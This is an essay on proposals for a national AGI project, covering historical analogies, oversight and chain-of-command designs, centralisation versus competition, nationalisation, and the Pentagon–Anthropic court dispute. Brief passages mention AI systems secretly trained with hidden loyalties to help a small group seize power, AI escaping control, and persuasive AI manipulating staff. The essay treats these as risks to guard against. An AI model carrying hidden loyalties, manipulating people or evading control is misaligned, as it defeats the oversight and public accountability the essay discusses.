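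The other three differences were about people, money and fear. Many of the world's best physicists had fled Europe for America, and the war put nearly all of them to work on one goal, while AI researchers worked for many competing companies. Only a rich state at war was likely to spend the equivalent of $30 billion on one project. In peacetime, Congress had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, when its cost reached $12 billion. The bomb's makers were also terrified that Hitler would get there first, and nothing about AI frightened people as much.

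Some of this no longer holds. Companies now spend wartime sums on AI, and they have made much progress without a theory of intelligence, largely by building bigger systems. The "trillion-dollar cluster" of computers that Aschenbrenner imagines would be mainly a construction project, like the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. But the goal is still vague. The commission defines AGI as matching or exceeding people at all mental tasks, and also as beating the sharpest minds at every one. A system could meet the first standard but not the second, so it is unclear when the race would end.

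The Americans raced to build the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first, but they had badly overestimated its progress. Martin and Halina note that Germany was nowhere near a working weapon by the end of the war, though the Allies did not know that. The commission's proposal may also rest on an overestimate of a rival's progress.

Martin and Halina found one real similarity between the Manhattan Project and AI development, which is that success depends on managing a technology's consequences as well as making it work. In the Franck Report, a group of nuclear physicists at the University of Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb as a weapon. They foresaw an arms race, great difficulty in agreeing on international controls, and damage to America's moral authority. The government used the bomb anyway. Martin and Halina expect AI's makers to have just as little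 say over its use. Aschenbrenner would probably accept that, since he wants elected governments to make such decisions, but the Franck Report shows that a government can ignore good advice.

They suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison. It began in private hands, spread piecemeal, and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

### Why a takeover may not come

Private ownership is a further obstacle. In 1942 there was no atomic weapons industry for the American government to take over. Poneman (2024) observes in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that private companies hold most of the expertise, intellectual property and investment in AI. He thinks governments have already lost the chance to monopolise the technology.

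A government that needs advanced AI can buy access to it, regulate the companies that make it, or help protect their data centres, all of which are cheaper than taking over the companies. Each option would address some of the fears said to make a takeover inevitable. The Genesis Mission shows that buying access is practical, at least for science.

Aschenbrenner's argument requires the government to have command, including the power to halt a training run or forbid a release. A supply contract doesn't give it that authority. He might say that contracts are what he predicted, but the Pentagon already buys from technology companies, so counting them would make his forecast very easy to satisfy. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a longer design for a national-security project, sensibly treats ownership, funding and the chain of command as separate subjects.

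### Apollo as the alternative

In April 2025 Chessen and Martell (2025), a former diplomat and a former head of AI at the Pentagon, proposed the Apollo programme as a better precedent in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*. They accepted that the United States needs to lead in AGI and that a very large programme may be the way to do it. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 per cent of national output a year, which would be $100 billion today. But Apollo was public and civilian, and they thought people admired it for its openness.

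Trust is central to their case. They argue that nuclear power caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but never escaped its association with the bomb, and that secret military work could make people distrust AI in the same way. The reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl surely mattered too. They also doubt that America would outbuild China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity much faster.

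Their programme would teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, and pay for research that companies neglect. It would also expand energy supply, build shared data resources, and guard costly models against theft. It would use diplomacy with China to try to stop the competition from turning into an arms race.

Chessen and Martell disagree with Aschenbrenner mainly about what AGI would be. They expect a general-purpose technology whose benefits go to the country that uses it most widely, rather than a "wonder weapon". If they are right, secrecy would hold America back, but if a few months' lead can settle a war, as Aschenbrenner believes, a programme of schools and small-business advice would be far too slow. Nobody can test which view is right before such systems exist, though a government could fund wide use of today's AI while protecting the most dangerous models.

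Apollo also differed from CERN because one country ran it, to beat the Soviet Union. These two American critics of the Manhattan Project model still wanted a national race, but one run in the open.

### Who would give the orders

Gibbons, writing in September 2026, accepts part of the nuclear comparison. She agrees that it is dangerous to leave enormous decisions to one person, and the heads of AI companies make such decisions when they release a model that others could misuse. The harm from misuse is slower and less direct than a missile strike because it depends on what users later do. She wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

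But the comparison also raises a problem for Aschenbrenner, who asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in command of the nuclear arsenal. The American president already has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, as Gibbons explains. Polling suggests that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and some members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use the weapons first. Several other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

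A government AGI project that copied the nuclear chain of command could therefore move power from a chief executive to a president and leave it just as concentrated. Aschenbrenner would answer that voters and courts can restrain a president in ways they cannot restrain a company's owner. But presidential elections come every four years, and he expects the critical period to be one "insane year" in which the situation changes every week.

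## What accountability advocates now expect of a public AGI project

Accountability advocates, who argue that those who build or direct AI must answer to the public, also worry about who would give the orders. They think someone outside a project should be able to demand reasons for its decisions, and to correct, stop or punish the people who made them.

Before 2023, the argument over public AI was mostly about who would get to use it. Marcus wanted published results, Stanford's planners wanted computers for academics, and AI Now and Data & Society wanted research that did not depend on the big companies. By 2025, people were asking how many officials should have to approve an order, whether legislators and courts could step in, and how an employee could safely report wrongdoing. These demands suit a different kind of project, because a superintelligence under one official's command could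 threaten everybody, while denying a university time on a public computer is unfair to its researchers.

### Who changed and who joined

In 2021 the AI Now Institute advised against NAIRR because it expected public money to end up with the dominant companies. In its 2025 report, the institute describes the contest over AI as "a fight about power, not progress" and recommends five lines of action, none of which is a design for a government AGI project. The five include organising workers, a "zero-trust" policy agenda and public innovation "without AI at the center".

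The institute still distrusts the companies, but its view of the government has changed. In 2021 it wanted federal agencies to bring in social researchers. In 2025 it urged campaigns alongside federal workers' unions against the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk. It argued that DOGE had used talk of AI and efficiency as cover for dismantling public services and centralising power.

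AI Now also encourages local opposition to data centres, and notes that community campaigns in the Netherlands and Chile led to pauses in construction. A crash programme for AGI would need very large data centres, so AI Now would probably oppose it long before any discussion of its chain of command.

Most of the people now proposing checks on an AGI project were not prominent in the debate over NAIRR. They include Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI, and Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI. The list of demands therefore grew mainly because newcomers raised a concern that had not been part of the earlier debate.

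### A national project with checks built in

Harris and Harris want the United States to be ready to build superintelligence securely. They also think the project would fail if the people in control used it to undermine American ideals, even if it met all its other aims. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including constitutional lawyers, and took the nuclear chain of command as their starting point.

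Under their plan, several people would independently approve each major decision. The overseers would talk directly to the researchers, because the Harrises found that some companies use their policy teams to filter what officials hear. Researchers would have whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems. The project would also need a way to halt if it found a serious security breach, evidence that nobody could control the AI, or signs that oversight itself was failing. One suggestion, which has no nuclear equivalent, is that no member of staff could question a sufficiently persuasive system alone, in case it manipulated them.

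Much of this is still a list of questions. Harris and Harris do not say how many people should sign off, which decisions count as major, or who would check the chain of command for foreign influence. They want elected representatives to have the final say, as with the armed forces, but ask how to arrange that without answering. Their discussion of command leaves out the courts. They acknowledge that checks take time and that, for security, the group in control "needs to remain small".

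They also point out that officers below the president can have authority to launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances, and they would similarly let operators make narrowly defined urgent decisions. This is sensible for a cyberattack that unfolds in seconds, but it means even their model allows some decisions without several signatures.

### One project or several

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that checks of this kind would hold. They argue in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that rival projects restrain one another, because a competitor has the expertise to spot malpractice and a reason to expose it. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems, so the rest of society does not fall far behind the people who build them.

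A merger would remove both restraints. It would also bring the project closer to the White House, since a single project would get more of the president's attention. Hadshar and Davidson worry in particular about "secret loyalties", where someone secretly trains an AI system to serve one person or group. Such a system would be harder to detect with fewer independent experts, and a small group could use it to seize power.

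Accountability advocates accept that careful design would help. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying or investing in media companies. But a government project may lose nothing by dropping its own rules, unlike a company, which loses customers when it stops selling good products. Advocates ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring the checks on it once it had enormous power.

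On the other hand, a single project would mean less racing between Western companies, and it would probably have more money for security and fewer systems to protect. Hadshar and Davidson reply that governments could regulate the racing and help several companies with their security. They also fear that a single project would provoke China into moving faster and trying harder to steal the model's weights. Their best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad", though they stress how uncertain they are.

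The argument about incentives is persuasive, and superintelligence is safer with three competing chief executives than with one ruler. But competition does not make those executives accountable to the public, which did not choose them.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a government-led project run by a coalition of democracies under temporary rules, with a fixed share of the votes for each country. This seems to be the opposite recommendation, but the argument covers only the possibility that the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government. For anyone who takes that possibility seriously, a membership like CERN's matters more than the number of competitors.

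### A public option or public ownership

A government can also build its own AI and leave the companies alone. Security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders made this case in June 2026 in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, which discusses the senator's proposal for a public fund that would own shares in AI companies. Schneier and Sanders (2026) describe public AI as a complement to regulation and think it more likely than public shareholding to change how companies behave. Public AI keeps the old aims of access and independence, but it does little about a private company that builds something dangerous, so they want regulation as well.

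Two months later, Schneier and Sanders (2026) went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposing to split each failed company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The data centres would become regulated utilities under local or regional ownership. Schneier and Sanders cite Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as countries that already run public AI laboratories.

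Schneier and Sanders do not propose an AGI project. They call the aim of replacing people with AGI "fanciful" and "anti-social", and would limit how much computing goes into training. Their plan also depends on a market collapse that has not happened. Several readers of Schneier's blog objected that the present administration would not run the laboratories for the public's benefit, and nothing in the plan stops a president from using the laboratories for other purposes.

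Spencer Ackerman, a national-security journalist, wants the government to nationalize the AI companies without waiting for a collapse. At the end of October, Ackerman (2026) wrote in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that they hold "a weapon of mass destruction". When readers took this for a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get nothing. He calls the issue "a sovereignty question" and would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The Fifth Amendment is an obstacle because it requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

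By then nationalisation was no longer a fringe subject. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, had warned other technology executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize". According to Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026), President Trump was considering public stakes in AI companies, and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned against both the stakes and nationalisation. Adam Thierer opposed the whole idea in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He sees it as the latest of many calls for central control made in response to new information technologies.

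Some critics reject any new Manhattan Project, however well designed. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* replies to the Energy Department's 2025 social media post. It argues that wartime secrecy suppressed scientists' dissent, and notes that Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign from the original project on ethical grounds. It calls instead for a global, demilitarised effort, close in spirit to CERN, but gives no plan for one.

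### Where the new demands came from

The Manhattan Project comparison prompted some of this work. Harris and Harris cite both Aschenbrenner and the commission's recommendation, and Common Dreams was answering an official who had made the comparison. Hadshar and Davidson were responding more generally to plans for merging Western AGI development.

Faster progress in AI explains at least as much. Harris and Harris were writing in April 2025, when people in the laboratories told them that AI might automate most software engineering within a year. Aschenbrenner's fear of a chief executive who no longer needs employees would make sense even if nobody had mentioned the Manhattan Project. Fortune linked the talk of nationalisation to job losses, including a fall of about 20 per cent in employment among the youngest software developers since 2024. Ackerman points to AI researchers' warnings of extinction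 and to their employers' finances.

The change of administration in 2025 is a third cause of AI Now's new hostility to government power. DOGE alarmed AI Now even though it involved neither AGI nor a crash programme. The comparison with the atomic bomb therefore explains the detailed proposals about command much better than it explains AI Now's report or the calls to seize the companies.

### Can a secret project have overseers?

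During the war, the few legislators who knew about the bomb could vote on funds but could not review the project's work. After 1946 a joint committee of Congress oversaw atomic research that was still closely guarded, so a legislature can oversee work that is kept secret from the public.

But the committee came too late to influence the decision to use the bomb. This supports Harris and Harris's argument that the checks must exist before anyone needs them. It also lends some support to Common Dreams's argument, since a government in a hurry has little reason to create overseers who might slow it down.

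An AGI project would at least be harder to hide than the Manhattan Project was. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that its energy use would reveal it to foreign rivals. Congress would therefore know that the project existed, whereas most members did not know about the earlier project in 1944. The secrets inside the data centre would be what the system could do, who could instruct it, and what it had already done. A committee would need cleared experts to examine those things directly. Otherwise, it would have to rely on what the project's managers told it.

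### To whom does it report?

The Genesis Mission is an example of how a president may set up a large AI programme that Congress has not designed. Under the order in the Federal Register, the energy secretary must report to the president each year, through the science adviser and the budget director, on the platform's capabilities, its users, research results, partnerships with companies and any further powers the secretary needs. The report need not cover accidents, misuse or security breaches, and the secretary does not have to send it to Congress.

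The order also includes the standard provision that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a scientist or citizen could not sue to make the secretary follow it.

NAIRR would also have answered mainly to the executive, because federal agencies would have set its strategy and its boards could only advise. The larger difference is that the full programme needed an act of Congress, which would have let legislators write its duties into law.

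Congress controls the Genesis Mission's budget and has already refused part of it. That control may be enough for a science programme, but it would be a weaker check on an AGI project, because companies can supply what Congress won't. Companies have already pledged about five times what the Senate's draft would allow for the Genesis Mission.

### Can anyone refuse the government?

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put this question before two courts in 2026. The facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most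 of its restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

The Pentagon argued that the government decides how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. This is also an accountability argument, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Anthropic agreed that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon, but said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

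On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Ackerman would use the same law to take AI away from its owners. Hegseth's use of it would have removed a limit on government surveillance, so advocates who want to strengthen that power should consider who will hold it.

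After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that these actions were unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism and that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

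A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected the company's free speech and due process claims. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and Lin's ruling remained in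 force.

The ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups, had taken the company's side early on. Their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) asked the appeals court for permission to support temporary relief. If the worry is that too much power will collect in one place, a supplier that can say no to an elected government is useful, even if it is a large company. The technology industry had its own interest in the outcome, and *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade association CCIA, warned of more uncertainty for contractors.

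Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges that a dissatisfied government could decline to buy the product, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government had that option because other companies sold similar models. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Although Anthropic could keep its own model out of certain uses, with serious consequences for the company, it could not stop the government from trying to do the same things with another company's model.

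The courts took six months to issue a first final ruling and nearly seven to issue a conflicting one, which is quick for litigation but very slow for Aschenbrenner's "insane year". A merged national project would also have no outside supplier that could refuse, only its own staff. Harris and Harris would give staff a duty to report problems but do not propose a right to decline an order.
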